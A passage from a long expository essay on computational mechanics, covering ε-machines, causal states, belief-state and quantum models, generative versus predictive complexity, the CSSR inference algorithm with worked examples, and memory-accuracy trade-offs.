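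According to Shalizi, Frank Knight's 1975 version of the construction does not need discrete values, discrete time or stationarity. In *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024), Jurgens and Brodu estimated causal states from continuous measurements, including monthly sunspot numbers and more than a decade of observations of a crop field. Their theory still uses discrete time steps, but it replaces stationarity with *conditional stationarity*, which means that a given past always implies the same probabilities for the future, even if some pasts are more common at one time than at another. If the toy climate always began with a wet day, its first week would be wetter than average, so it would not be stationary. It would be conditionally stationary, because each day would still repeat the previous day's weather with probability 3/4.

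For systems that extend in space, Shalizi replaces the past with all the earlier points in space and time that could have affected a given point, and the future with all the later points that it could affect. Almost all of the arguments still hold. He has not seen a satisfying version for purely spatial patterns, such as a still image.

Using outside information requires a larger change to the theory. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends it to systems that respond to inputs. As Shalizi explains, the states of such a system group joint histories of inputs and outputs, and they predict the system's response to further inputs but not the inputs themselves. Shalizi and Crutchfield defend the original exclusion of outside information with the example of two copies of a document. One copy predicts the other almost perfectly, but it would do so whether the text was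 a careful scientific paper or gibberish, so the successful prediction reveals nothing about the pattern in the text. This is a good reason to exclude outside information from a definition of pattern, but a weaker reason to exclude it from a forecast. A weather forecaster with a barometer can add its readings to the record, and the enlarged record is a new process with its own ε-machine.

### Comparison with shortest programs

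*Kolmogorov complexity* is another attempt to measure structure without arbitrary choices. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. It depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in language 2 will run in language 1 if one puts an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has a fixed length. The same holds the other way round, so

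|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. For very long strings the constant hardly matters. For short ones it can exceed the quantity being measured, because anyone can design a language in which a favourite string of a thousand digits has a one-bit program.

The definition of the ε-machine uses probabilities and no programming language, so everyone who calculates Cμ for the golden mean process gets 0.918 bits, with no additive constant that depends on the language. This independence holds for the memory needed to run the machine, which Cμ measures, but not for the length of the machine's written specification. A coin whose probability of heads has an endless, patternless decimal expansion takes far longer to specify than one that lands heads with probability 0.7, but each has one causal state and a Cμ of zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield stress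 that Cμ "is not a description length".

Kolmogorov complexity is also high for random data. The shortest program for a long record of fair coin tosses is typically about as long as the record, whereas Cμ for the coin-toss process is zero. For a typical long record of the golden mean process, the shortest program has about 2/3 bit per symbol, which is the entropy rate. Cμ is closer to *algorithmic sophistication*, which counts only the part of a short description that states the regularities, not the random details. Shalizi equates Cμ with the expected value of this sophistication.

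Another drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it for every string, whereas the ε-machine is easy to compute from any finite unifilar model. But Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string, while the ε-machine requires a probability for every string that might have occurred. For example, the string 10110111 has a shortest program in any given language, but it could have come from the golden mean process or from a fair coin, which have different ε-machines.

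## Smaller models outside the theorem's scope

The minimality theorem covers only models whose state is a function of the past. It also assumes classical memory, in which an observer can always tell different stored values apart. Models that drop either condition can produce exactly the same process with less memory.

Many hidden Markov models do not satisfy the first condition. A *generator* is any hidden-state model that produces the process with the right probabilities, even if an observer can't infer its state from the past. It need not be unifilar, so an observer who knows the present state and sees the next symbol may still not know the next state.

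### Belief states

Someone who knows a generator's probabilities but cannot see its state can still keep a *belief state*, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Let T(s) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the generator, when in state i, emits s and moves to state j. If the belief is a row of numbers η, then seeing s changes it to

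η′ = η T(s) / P(s | η),

where P(s | η) is the sum of the entries of η T(s). The multiplication gives the probability of seeing s and ending in each state. The sum is the total probability of s, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to 1. Before the first symbol, the belief consists of the long-run frequencies of the states.

This updating is extra work that the generator does not do. Even an observer who knows the generator completely must infer which state it is in, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

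The belief states and the transitions between them form a new model of the same process, the *mixed-state presentation*. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) build it in *Divergent Predictive States* by applying the update rule for every possible symbol, adding any new belief, and repeating until no new beliefs appear. This procedure may never end. The new model is unifilar even if the generator is not, because the old belief and the symbol determine the new belief. A belief is a function of the past and fixes the probability of every future, so it is a sufficient predictor. By the refinement lemma, it therefore determines the causal state. Merging any beliefs that imply the same futures gives the ε-machine.

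### Two hidden states, infinitely many causal states

The *simple nonunifilar source* has two hidden states. In state A it always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with probability 1/2 each. In state B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, with probability 1/2 each. It spends half its time in each state, so its memory is 1 bit.

After a 0, the source must be in A, so the belief is (1, 0), with the probability of A written first. If a 1 follows, the multiplication gives (1/2, 1/2), which adds up to 1. A second 1 gives (1/4, 1/2), which adds up to 3/4, so dividing by 3/4 gives the new belief, (1/3, 2/3). After n ones, the source may have stayed in A, or it may have moved to B at any of the n steps. Each of these n + 1 histories has probability 1/2ⁿ, and n of them end in B, so the probability of B is n/(n+1). The probability that the next symbol is 0 is half that.

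| Ones since the last 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the source is in B | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Probability that the next symbol is 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 |
| Long-run frequency of this count | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/8 | 5/64 |

The forecast in the third row differs for every count, so no two counts belong to the same causal state. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, conclude that an exact predictor must remember how many symbols have passed since the last 0, a number with no upper limit. The entropy is still finite because long runs of ones are rare. The count n has probability (n+1)/2ⁿ⁺², which gives a Cμ of about 2.71 bits. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* reports the same figure and warns that calculating the complexity from the two-state diagram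 would give only 1 bit.

The hidden state also predicts the next symbol better than the whole past does. The next symbol is certain in A and a fair coin toss in B, so knowing the state leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits, whereas knowing the entire past leaves about 0.678 bits. This does not contradict the Old Country Lemma, which covers only summaries of the past. When the source moves from A to B, it emits a 1 that looks like any other, so the past never shows whether the move has happened. The hidden state therefore carries information about the future that the past lacks, and the argument that a rival's state determines the causal state does not apply to it.

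### Mess3 and uncountably many states

The causal states of the simple nonunifilar source can at least be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. With three hidden states even this can fail. The *Mess3* process has three hidden states, 1, 2 and 3, and three symbols, a, b and c. In the version that Jurgens and Crutchfield analyse, the generator moves to each of the other two states with probability x, or else stays where it is. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state (a for 1, b for 2, c for 3) with probability α, and otherwise one of the two wrong symbols at random. The observer thus receives unreliable reports of a changing state. With α = 0.79 and x = 0.11, the update rule gives these beliefs:

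| Symbols seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| a | 0.790 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| a, then a | 0.930 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| a, then b | 0.294 | 0.623 | 0.083 |
| b, then a | 0.623 | 0.294 | 0.083 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. Every symbol shrinks the set of possible beliefs into a smaller region towards the matching corner. For these values of α and x, the three regions do not overlap, so one can tell the last symbol from the belief's position. Each region contains three smaller ones, one for each possible preceding symbol, and this nesting continues without end. The beliefs therefore form a fractal in which each infinite past has its own point.

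There are *uncountably* many infinite sequences of three symbols, so no numbered list, even an endless one, can include them all. Different beliefs also give different probabilities for the next symbol, so none of them merge, and Mess3 has uncountably many causal states. An exact predictor needs all of these states. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) notes that the probability of the subdivisions falls exponentially, so a forecaster loses little by ignoring the finest distinctions.

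The number of causal states can change abruptly with α. If α is exactly 1/3, the symbols are unrelated to the hidden states and the process behaves like rolls of a fair three-sided die, with one causal state. Jurgens and Crutchfield note that even a tiny departure from 1/3 can make the set of causal states uncountable again.

### When Cμ is infinite

With uncountably many causal states, Cμ generally diverges, so it no longer distinguishes one process from another. Jurgens and Crutchfield replace it with the rate at which it diverges. Divide the triangle of beliefs into cells of side ε and let H(ε) be the entropy of the cell that contains the current belief. The *statistical complexity dimension* is

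dμ = lim H(ε) / log₂(1/ε) as ε shrinks to zero.

Halving each cell's side length therefore adds about dμ bits to the memory. A process with finite Cμ has dμ = 0. With three hidden states, dμ is at most 2 because the triangle is two-dimensional.

For a generator with two hidden states there is a simple formula, provided that the regions for different symbols do not overlap:

dμ = hμ / |λ|,

where λ is the average logarithm of the factor by which an update changes the distance between nearby beliefs. Each symbol supplies hμ bits about where the new belief lies and shrinks the scale by the factor that λ measures. If the regions overlap, different pasts can lead to the same place and the formula gives only an upper bound. The bound can be very poor. In Mess3 with α = 1/3 and small x, the version of the formula for three states gives 2, although the correct value is zero.

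The dimension describes the process only after equivalent beliefs have merged. Jurgens and Crutchfield give a three-state generator whose beliefs form the Sierpinski triangle, a fractal of dimension log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. But the generator's three symbols are equally likely whatever the belief, so the process is again a fair three-sided die. They describe such redundancy as rare and give a test for it.

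Processes in continuous time often have uncountably many causal states too. For these, *Statistical Signatures of Structural Organization* (2015) uses differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities. Its value depends on the coordinates. If the causal state is the time since the last event, switching from minutes to seconds adds log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits but doesn't change the dimension.

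### Generating and predicting

Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, compare the two tasks to a mouse that must generate an escape path and a fox that must predict it. The least entropy that the hidden states of any generator can have is the *generative complexity*, Cg. It satisfies

E ≤ Cg ≤ Cμ,

as *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) explains. The upper bound holds because the ε-machine is itself a generator. The lower bound holds because the hidden state has to carry all the information that links the past to the future. For the simple nonunifilar source E is about 0.147 bits, so Cg lies between 0.147 and 1 bit, well below the 2.71 bits needed for prediction.

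When E equals Cμ, no generator can be smaller than the ε-machine. According to *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024), the two quantities are equal exactly when the present state and the symbol that led to it always identify the previous state. The even process meets this condition, but the golden mean process does not, because a 1 can lead to state A from either state.

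Suppose again that each day in the toy climate repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.51, which leaves Cμ at 1 bit. In 2009 Wolfgang Löhr and Nihat Ay published a three-state generator for processes of this kind. Its states amount to "copy wet", "copy dry" and "toss a fair coin". It copies the previous day on 2% of days and tosses the coin on the other 98%, so the probability of repetition is 0.02 + 0.98/2 = 0.51, as required. The three states have probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, and their entropy is only 0.16 bits. The generator has more states than the ε-machine but less entropy, because it is nearly always in the coin-tossing state.

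The saving disappears when the weather is more persistent. With the original repetition probability of 3/4, the generator copies on half the days and its states have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues put the break-even point at a repetition probability of about 0.61. They also prove that the three-state model is never the smallest, and they construct the smallest generator for every process with two symbols in which only the last symbol matters. For the original toy climate, their construction gives two states:

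| State | Today's weather | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| W | always wet | W with probability 2/3, M with probability 1/3 |
| M | dry with probability 3/4, wet with probability 1/4 | M after a dry day; after a wet day, W with probability 2/3 or M with probability 1/3 |

After a wet day, the next day is wet with probability 2/3 + (1/3)(1/4) = 3/4, as it should be. The generator is in W one third of the time, so the entropy of its state is 0.918 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit that a predictor needs. Someone who sees only the weather cannot be sure which state the generator is in after a wet day.

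Swapping "wet" and "dry" throughout gives a second generator of the same size, and no renaming of the states turns one into the other. Ruebeck and colleagues report a similar pair for a process that usually switches symbols. The smallest generator is therefore not always unique. It is also hard to find. *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* notes that no systematic method exists for calculating Cg. Löhr proved in 2012 that when a sequence of processes approaches a limit, the limit's Cg is never larger than that of the processes close to it. In the toy climate, Cg falls smoothly to zero as the repetition probability approaches 0.5, unlike Cμ.

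### Quantum memory

Quantum models keep the condition that the past determines the memory state, but they drop the assumption that memory is classical. In 2012 Mile Gu and colleagues showed that a quantum model can reproduce a classical process with less memory than the process's ε-machine uses.

A quantum model can use less memory because its states can overlap. The overlap between two quantum states ranges from 0, where a measurement can always tell them apart, to 1, where they are the same state. In between, no measurement can tell them apart with certainty. The golden mean process has some crypticity, meaning that even the whole future does not always reveal whether the process started in A or B. A classical memory still stores the full distinction between A and B, whereas a quantum memory can store them as overlapping states.

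Ho, Gu and Elliott (2020), in *Robust inference of memory structure for efficient quantum modelling of stochastic processes*, describe how such a model runs. At each step the memory interacts with a blank probe. Measuring the probe produces a symbol with the right probability and leaves the memory in the quantum state for the next causal state. In the standard construction, the overlap of the memory states for causal states i and j is

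c = Σ √(P(w | i) P(w | j)),

where the sum runs over futures w that are long enough to make the next memory state the same for both i and j. In the golden mean process one symbol is enough. Only a 1 is possible from both states, with probability 1/2 from A and 1 from B, so c = √(1/2) ≈ 0.71.

The memory is the *von Neumann entropy*, the quantum version of Shannon entropy, and it falls as the overlap grows. For the golden mean process it is about 0.55 bits, compared with 0.918 for the ε-machine. The even process has no crypticity, so the overlap is zero and the quantum model needs as much memory as the ε-machine.

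These figures are averages for many copies running together. A single quantum simulator of the golden mean process still needs one two-state quantum system, a qubit. Ho and colleagues report that the advantage over classical memory can grow without limit in some processes and that experiments have confirmed it. They also prove that the memory of the standard quantum model changes smoothly when the probabilities of the process change, whereas Cμ can jump. The toy climate shows the contrast:

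| Probability that a day repeats | E (bits) | Quantum model (bits) | Cg (bits) | Cμ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.355 | 0.918 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.650 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.139 | 1 |

Loomis and Crutchfield asked whether quantum models have a counterpart to the ε-machine, a single model that is smallest by every measure of memory. They considered models that represent each causal state by a definite, or "pure", quantum state. The standard construction is known to be the smallest by von Neumann entropy for the toy climate, but not in general. They give a four-state process for which it uses about 1.2 bits while another quantum model uses 1 bit.

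Their decisive counterexample is a process with three states, each of which repeats with probability 2/3 and switches to each of the others with probability 1/6:

| Model | Size of memory, log₂ of the number of dimensions | Entropy of memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| ε-machine | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Standard quantum model | 1.585 | 0.61 |
| Two-dimensional quantum model | 1 | 1 |

For a classical model, the number of dimensions is the number of states. The standard quantum model has less entropy, but the other, which has two dimensions, fits into a smaller quantum system. Loomis and Crutchfield prove that no other two-dimensional model generates the process, so no quantum model of this kind is smallest by both measures. The two-dimensional model is minimal if a single simulator has to fit into the least possible hardware, and the standard model is minimal if many simulators can share their memory.

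Loomis and Crutchfield cite pairs of processes in which the one with the larger classical memory, Cμ, needs the smaller quantum memory. They conclude that "there is no universal Ockham's Razor".

### Reading the record backwards

The ε-machine also depends on the direction of time. Consider a climate with sunny, cloudy and rainy days, all equally common in the long run:

| Today | Sunny tomorrow | Cloudy tomorrow | Rainy tomorrow |
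|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Cloudy | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Rainy | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Sunny and cloudy days lead to the same forecast, so a forecaster needs to remember only whether today is rainy. The two causal states, not rainy and rainy, have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and Cμ is 0.918 bits. Reading the record backwards means inferring yesterday's weather from today's. The day before a sunny day is never rainy, the day before a cloudy day is equally likely to be any of the three kinds, and the day before a rainy day is rainy with probability 2/3. These three distributions differ, so each kind of weather is its own causal state, and the backward Cμ is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The entropy rate, 1.279 bits per day, and the excess entropy, 0.306 bits, are the same in both directions.

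Some processes have no such asymmetry. Marzen and Crutchfield show that in the simple nonunifilar source the gaps between zeros are independent, so the record has the same statistics and the same Cμ in both directions. For processes that do have the asymmetry, Jurgens and Crutchfield's *Taxonomy of Prediction* combines the forward and backward machines in a "bidirectional machine" that can both predict the future and infer the past.

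The asymmetry is another source of small generators. Reversing every arrow of a machine, with the probabilities adjusted to match, gives a generator of the reversed process with the same state frequencies. In the three-weather example, *predicting* the reversed record takes 1.585 bits, but reversing the forward ε-machine *generates* it with only 0.918 bits.

### What the ε-machine describes

The 2021 paper by Jurgens and Crutchfield says that the states of an ε-machine "capture a process' structure and are not merely predictive". If "structure" means the mechanism that produces the symbols, the simple nonunifilar source is a counterexample. The source has two states, but its process has infinitely many causal states, which describe how an observer's confidence grows during a run of ones. An engineer who measures a Cμ of 2.71 bits cannot infer that the device stores that much, because only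 E sets a lower limit on its memory. Ruebeck and colleagues point out that the difference has physical consequences, because erasing memory releases a minimum amount of heat that depends on which machine the system implements.

A defender can reply that structure should be whatever the process itself determines, and that no one can learn the mechanism from the record. The ε-machine of the toy climate, the copy-or-toss generator and the two smallest generators all assign the same probability to every string of weather, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. The ε-machine is at least unique, which is a good reason to prefer it to an arbitrary generator. But the backward ε-machine is also unique and follows from the same probabilities, and Cg is a property of the process too, even when several generators attain it. Uniqueness therefore makes the forward ε-machine *the* structure of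 the process only if one has already decided that structure means what a classical observer must remember to predict the future.

Loomis and Crutchfield defend the ε-machine more modestly. Splitting its states never reduces its memory, and replacing them with overlapping quantum states never increases it. The ε-machine is therefore a fixed reference point between the two kinds of model, although it is not the smallest model of the process. The smaller models do not reduce what a forecaster with classical memory has to remember. Someone watching the simple nonunifilar source still has to count the ones, even if they know the source has only two states.

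## Finite data and tolerated error

Every machine so far came from exact probabilities. A forecaster with only a finite record must estimate these probabilities by counting, and chance makes the counts differ a little between pasts that belong to the same causal state. Grouping pasts only when their estimated forecasts match exactly would give nearly every past its own state, so the forecaster has to decide how large a difference to attribute to chance. Ho and colleagues treat this decision as setting a tolerance. Spurious states appear if the tolerance is too strict, and states that really differ are merged if it is too loose. The estimated Cμ therefore depends on the tolerance chosen.

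### Causal-state splitting reconstruction

Causal-state splitting reconstruction (CSSR) makes the decision with statistical tests. Cosma Shalizi, Kristina Shalizi (who also publishes as Klinkner) and Crutchfield introduced it in 2002, in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*. The user sets the length of the longest past to examine, L_max, and the significance level α, which is the probability that a test separates two pasts whose true forecasts are the same. The algorithm then works in three stages:

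1. Put every past in one state, whose forecast is the overall frequency of each symbol.
2. Lengthen the pasts by one symbol at a time, reaching further back. Test whether each longer past has different next-symbol frequencies from the state that contains its shorter version. If it does not, leave it in that state. If it does, move it to the existing state that matches it best, and create a new state only if none matches. Stop at L_max.
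3. Discard any state to which the process never returns. Then split any state in which the same next symbol leads different pasts to different states, and repeat until the machine is unifilar.

Testing only the next symbol is enough because the third stage leaves states that can update themselves.

The 2002 paper works through 10,000 symbols from the even process, with L_max = 3 and α = 0.01. Here A and B are the process's two causal states (an even or odd number of 1s since the last 0), while "start" and "X" are temporary:

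| Past ends in | Share followed by a 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| anything | 0.669 | start |
| 0 | 0.500 | new state, A |
| 1 | 0.752 | new state, X |
| 00, 10 | 0.495, 0.506 | stay in A |
| 01 | 1.000 | new state, B |
| 11 | 0.671 | moves to start |
| 000, 100, 110 | 0.505, 0.484, 0.506 | stay in A |
| 001, 101 | 1.000, 1.000 | stay in B |
| 011 | 0.508 | moves to A |
| 111 | 0.751 | moves to X |

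The start state and X contain only runs of 1s whose beginning the observer has not seen. Once a 0 appears, the process never returns to them, so CSSR discards both. A and B remain. The estimated probability of a 1 is 0.503 from A and 1.000 from B. Their transitions are already unifilar, so CSSR doesn't need to split either state.

The 001 process does need the third stage. The second stage merges pasts that end in 1 with pasts that end in 10, because a 0 follows both, and the third stage separates them again.

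CSSR recovers the even process from pasts of at most three symbols (L_max = 3), even though no fixed window of symbols always reveals the process's state. This works because one state can contain pasts with many different endings, and the transitions keep track of whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, however long the run. Older "context tree" methods give each state a single ending, so they need more and more states as L_max grows. Three is the smallest L_max that works, because with a limit of two CSSR cannot distinguish 011, which completes a pair, from 111, which may not.

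### How the settings change the answer

The probability that CSSR finds the wrong states falls to zero as the record grows, provided that the process is conditionally stationary and has finitely many causal states, each revealed by some finite string. The remaining forecast error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of symbols in the record. The simple nonunifilar source and the process that alternates between two biased coins do not meet these conditions.

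L_max must be long enough to reveal every state, but longer pasts occur less often, so their frequencies are less reliable. The number of strings of length L that a process typically produces grows as 2^(L·hμ), and estimates of their probabilities fail to converge once L reaches log₂N / hμ. For 10,000 symbols of the even process, this limit is about 20. If the entropy rate is unknown, its largest possible value, 1 bit per symbol for a binary alphabet, gives a limit of 13. Ho and colleagues, who estimate quantum models from the same kind of counts, suggest a more cautious rule of thumb that would allow a length of only 3.

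The significance level α matters less as the record grows, and in the limit of infinite data it does not matter. With a finite record, it determines which kind of mistake is more common. If 1,000 tests compare pasts from the same causal state, about ten will wrongly find a difference at α = 0.01 and about one at α = 0.001, but the stricter level also misses more real differences.

Shalizi and Shalizi report how the results change with the length of the record for the even process and for a seven-state process from experiments on human sequence prediction. They measure error as the total absolute difference between the true and predicted probabilities of all ten-symbol strings, which can be at most 2.

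| Symbols in record | Even process: mean number of states | Even process: error | Seven-state process: mean number of states | Seven-state process: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.10 | 5.1 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.19 | 6.6 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 7.2 | 0.06 |

The number of inferred states need not rise steadily to the correct number as L_max increases. If L_max is too large, poorly sampled pasts produce spurious states. There can also be too many states when L_max is too small, because the third stage may have to split an incorrect set of states many times to make it unifilar.

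Detecting a small difference between states can require a very long record. If each day in the toy climate repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.51, the two causal states give wet weather probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A direct comparison at α = 0.001 needs about 27,000 days, or 74 years, to have an even chance of detecting the difference. If the comparison misses it, the estimated Cμ is zero instead of 1 bit. The forecasts are almost as good either way, so the failure matters much more for measuring the climate's structure than for forecasting the weather.

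### Fast radio bursts

Fast radio bursts are millisecond flashes of radio waves, mostly from other galaxies, and some sources emit them repeatedly. Kimpson and O'Leary (2026), in *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts*, used CSSR to test whether the waiting times between bursts follow a pattern. They took waiting times from within observing sessions, joined the sessions end to end, and replaced each waiting time with one of four symbols, from the shortest quarter to the longest. With L_max = 5 and α = 0.001 they obtained these machines:

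| Source | Waiting times | States | Cμ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRB 20121102A | 1,613 | 3 | 1.116 |
| FRB 20201124A | 877 | 2 | 0.986 |
| FRB 20220912A | 193 | 1 | 0 |

To check whether chance could have produced the memory, the researchers shuffled each sequence 1,000 times and ran CSSR on the results. For each of the first two sources, fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave a Cμ as high as the real value, which is reasonable evidence that the waiting times are not independent. In further tests, they traced the memory to differences between observing sessions rather than to one burst influencing the next. The third source's single state is harder to interpret because each observation lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. When the researchers cut the other two records to 15-minute windows, nearly all the Cμ estimates fell to zero.

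The machines are much less certain than the presence of memory. With four symbols, there are 4,096 combinations of a five-symbol past and a next symbol. Even the longest record averages only 0.4 observations per combination, while the standard test needs at least a few. Kimpson and O'Leary therefore do not treat the number of states as physically meaningful. Randomly removing 72 of the first source's 1,652 bursts lowered its Cμ to below 0.5 bits in four trials out of five, and using three symbols instead of four gave a Cμ of zero for every source. The statistics of the sequences also change from session to session, which violates the stationarity that the theorem requires.

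### Continuous data without bins

Sorting waiting times into four bins discards most of their detail. Kernel ε-machines, which Jurgens and Brodu applied to real measurements in 2024, avoid this binning. A *kernel* is a function that scores the similarity of two sequences. The method uses it to represent the distribution of futures after each past as a point in an abstract space. Pasts with similar distributions lie close together, and with a suitable kernel only pasts with identical distributions share a point. Diffusion mapping then reduces the points to a few coordinates that can be plotted.

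The method doesn't need to list the causal states, so it can handle a process with uncountably many. In Mess3, for example, every forecast is a mixture of the forecasts from three hidden states, so all the points lie in a flat triangle. Jurgens and Brodu tested the method on sunspots, a crop field, and simulations of a pendulum and a butane molecule.

The method needs no bins or significance tests, but the user must still choose several settings, including how to compare two observations, how close they must be to count as similar, and how quickly observations lose weight as they recede into the past or future. The estimates converge as the record grows if the process meets the theory's conditions, but the rate of convergence can be hard to determine, so choosing the settings for a finite record requires judgement.

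### Accepting error on purpose

A forecaster who knows all the probabilities exactly may still prefer a smaller model that predicts slightly less well. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, turn this preference into an optimisation problem. Let R be the group in which a summary puts the past. The best summary minimises

I[past; R] − β · I[R; future].

The first term is the memory the summary uses, and the second rewards prediction. β is the most memory, in bits, that the forecaster will use to gain one bit of information about the future. (Still and colleagues use λ = 1/β.) This method is a version of the information bottleneck, a general way to compress data while keeping what is relevant to some other quantity.

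The summary may assign a past to a group at random, with fixed probabilities. The best assignment satisfies

P(r | past) ∝ P(r) · 2^(−β·D),

where D is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the future using group r's forecast instead of the correct one. Groups with worse forecasts get less weight. As β grows, all the weight moves to the group with the closest forecast and the randomness disappears.

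In that limit we recover the causal states. All sufficient predictors carry the same information about the future, E, so they differ only in the memory term, and the causal states have the least memory. The memory term has to stay in the formula, however small its relative weight, because without it all sufficient predictors would tie.

### From two states to one

The golden mean process is simple enough to solve by hand. Its causal states need 0.918 bits of memory and carry 0.252 bits of information about the future. Reducing the model to one state eliminates both the memory and that information. The one-state model always assigns probability 2/3 to a 1, which adds about 252 bits to an efficient encoding of a thousand symbols. About one in nine of the adjacent pairs it generates is 00, which the real process never produces.

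There are models in between. They flag some of the pasts that end in 0, chosen at random, and lump the rest with the pasts that end in 1:

| β | Share of pasts ending in 0 that the best model flags | Memory (bits) | Information about the future (bits) | Uncertainty about the next symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.71 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 3.15 | 50% | 0.317 | 0.109 | 0.809 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.758 | 0.226 | 0.692 |
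| 10 | 99.8% | 0.911 | 0.251 | 0.667 |
| limit of large β | 100% | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |

The threshold comes from the memory needed for a flag that is raised rarely, and only when the past ends in 0. One past in three ends in 0, so learning that this past does takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. It raises the probability of a 1 from 2/3 to certainty, which improves prediction by log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits. Each bit of prediction therefore requires at least 1.585/0.585 ≈ 2.71 bits of memory, and a forecaster unwilling to use that much should remember nothing.

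Plotting the most information about the future that a model can capture against the memory it uses gives a curve whose shape depends on the process. Still and colleagues calculated this curve for a process that emits two fair random bits and then a third symbol that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For pasts of three symbols and futures of two, the exact model has eight states. The best four-state model uses a third of the exact model's memory and keeps half of the predictive information. Keeping 90% of the information takes about 70% of the memory.

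The process that repeats 0011 forever has no such favorable trade-off. It has four causal states and needs 2 bits of memory. A two-state model needs 1 bit but can predict only whether the next two symbols will be equal or different, so it describes a perfectly regular sequence as partly random. Each bit of memory adds exactly one bit of prediction, so the curve is a straight line. No value of β makes the two-state model the unique best choice. When β is below 1, the best model has a single state, when β is above 1, it has all four, and when β is exactly 1, every point on the line is equally good.

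### Choosing a place on the curve

Exact prediction therefore gives one model, whereas tolerating error gives a curve of models that trade memory against accuracy, and somebody has to choose a point on it. An engineer might fix the memory available, the accuracy required or the exchange rate β between them. The process determines the best model under each requirement, but not which requirement to impose. Dennett likewise left the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy to the observer.

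The process does narrow the choice, because the curve rules out any model that uses more memory than necessary for its accuracy. Still and colleagues suggest that abrupt changes along the curve reveal distinct scales of organisation. A jump in the number of groups gives a forecaster a reason to stop there that does not depend on personal preference. But a process may have several such jumps or, like the golden mean process, only the one where it first becomes worthwhile to use any memory for prediction.

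The curve also depends on measuring accuracy as information about the future. Someone who only wants to guess the next symbol of the golden mean process can use a single state and be just as accurate. Still and colleagues acknowledge that combining accuracy and memory with a fixed weighting is an ad hoc assumption, but argue that recovering the causal states greatly strengthens the case for it. That result supports the end of the curve better than the middle, because any rule that puts accuracy first and memory second leads to the same causal states, but different rules can select different approximations before that point.

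A finite record is another reason to limit the number of states. Extra states always seem to improve prediction on the data used to build them, because they fit the noise. Still and colleagues subtract an estimate of this false gain, which grows with the number of states and shrinks with the length of the record. For 100 symbols of the golden mean process, the correction is about 0.023 bits per state. The corrected score is highest at two states, the right number, and the estimated Cμ is 0.938 bits. For the even process, the method gives three states, because it keeps an extra one for short pasts that contain only 1s. The correction limits the model to detail the record can support, but it doesn't determine how much of that detail a forecaster should want.

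## How the ε-machine changes with what is observed

An ε-machine is built from a stream of symbols. An observer of a physical system produces this stream by applying an *observation map*, a function that assigns a symbol to each complete state of the system. Observers who apply different maps to the same system record different processes. The uniqueness theorem applies to each process separately, so each observer gets their own smallest exact predictor.

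### A clock and a coin

Consider a device with two parts. A clock bit alternates between 0 and 1, starting from either value with equal probability. A coin bit takes a fresh random value at every step, 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the clock shows. The complete state of the device is the pair of bits, so there are four possible states. Here is one run of eight steps, as five different observers would record it:

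| What the observer records | Record | Causal states | Cμ (bits) | hμ (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both (clock, then coin) | 01 11 00 11 00 10 01 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or: 1 if the bits differ | 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: 1 if both bits are 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the clock's last value determines all the later ones. In the second, the coin's past doesn't help predict later flips. In the third, someone who records both must remember the clock's last value, and the coin adds a bit of uncertainty at each step.

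The exclusive-or equals the coin when the clock shows 0 and the opposite of the coin when the clock shows 1. Either way it is a fair toss, independent of the earlier ones, so it has the same ε-machine as the coin. The AND is always 0 when the clock shows 0 and equals the coin when the clock shows 1. Its symbols therefore alternate between certain and random, with an average uncertainty of 1/2 bit per symbol. To use this pattern, a forecaster has to know which positions are random. Any 1 in the past identifies them, and an infinite past contains a 1 with probability 1.

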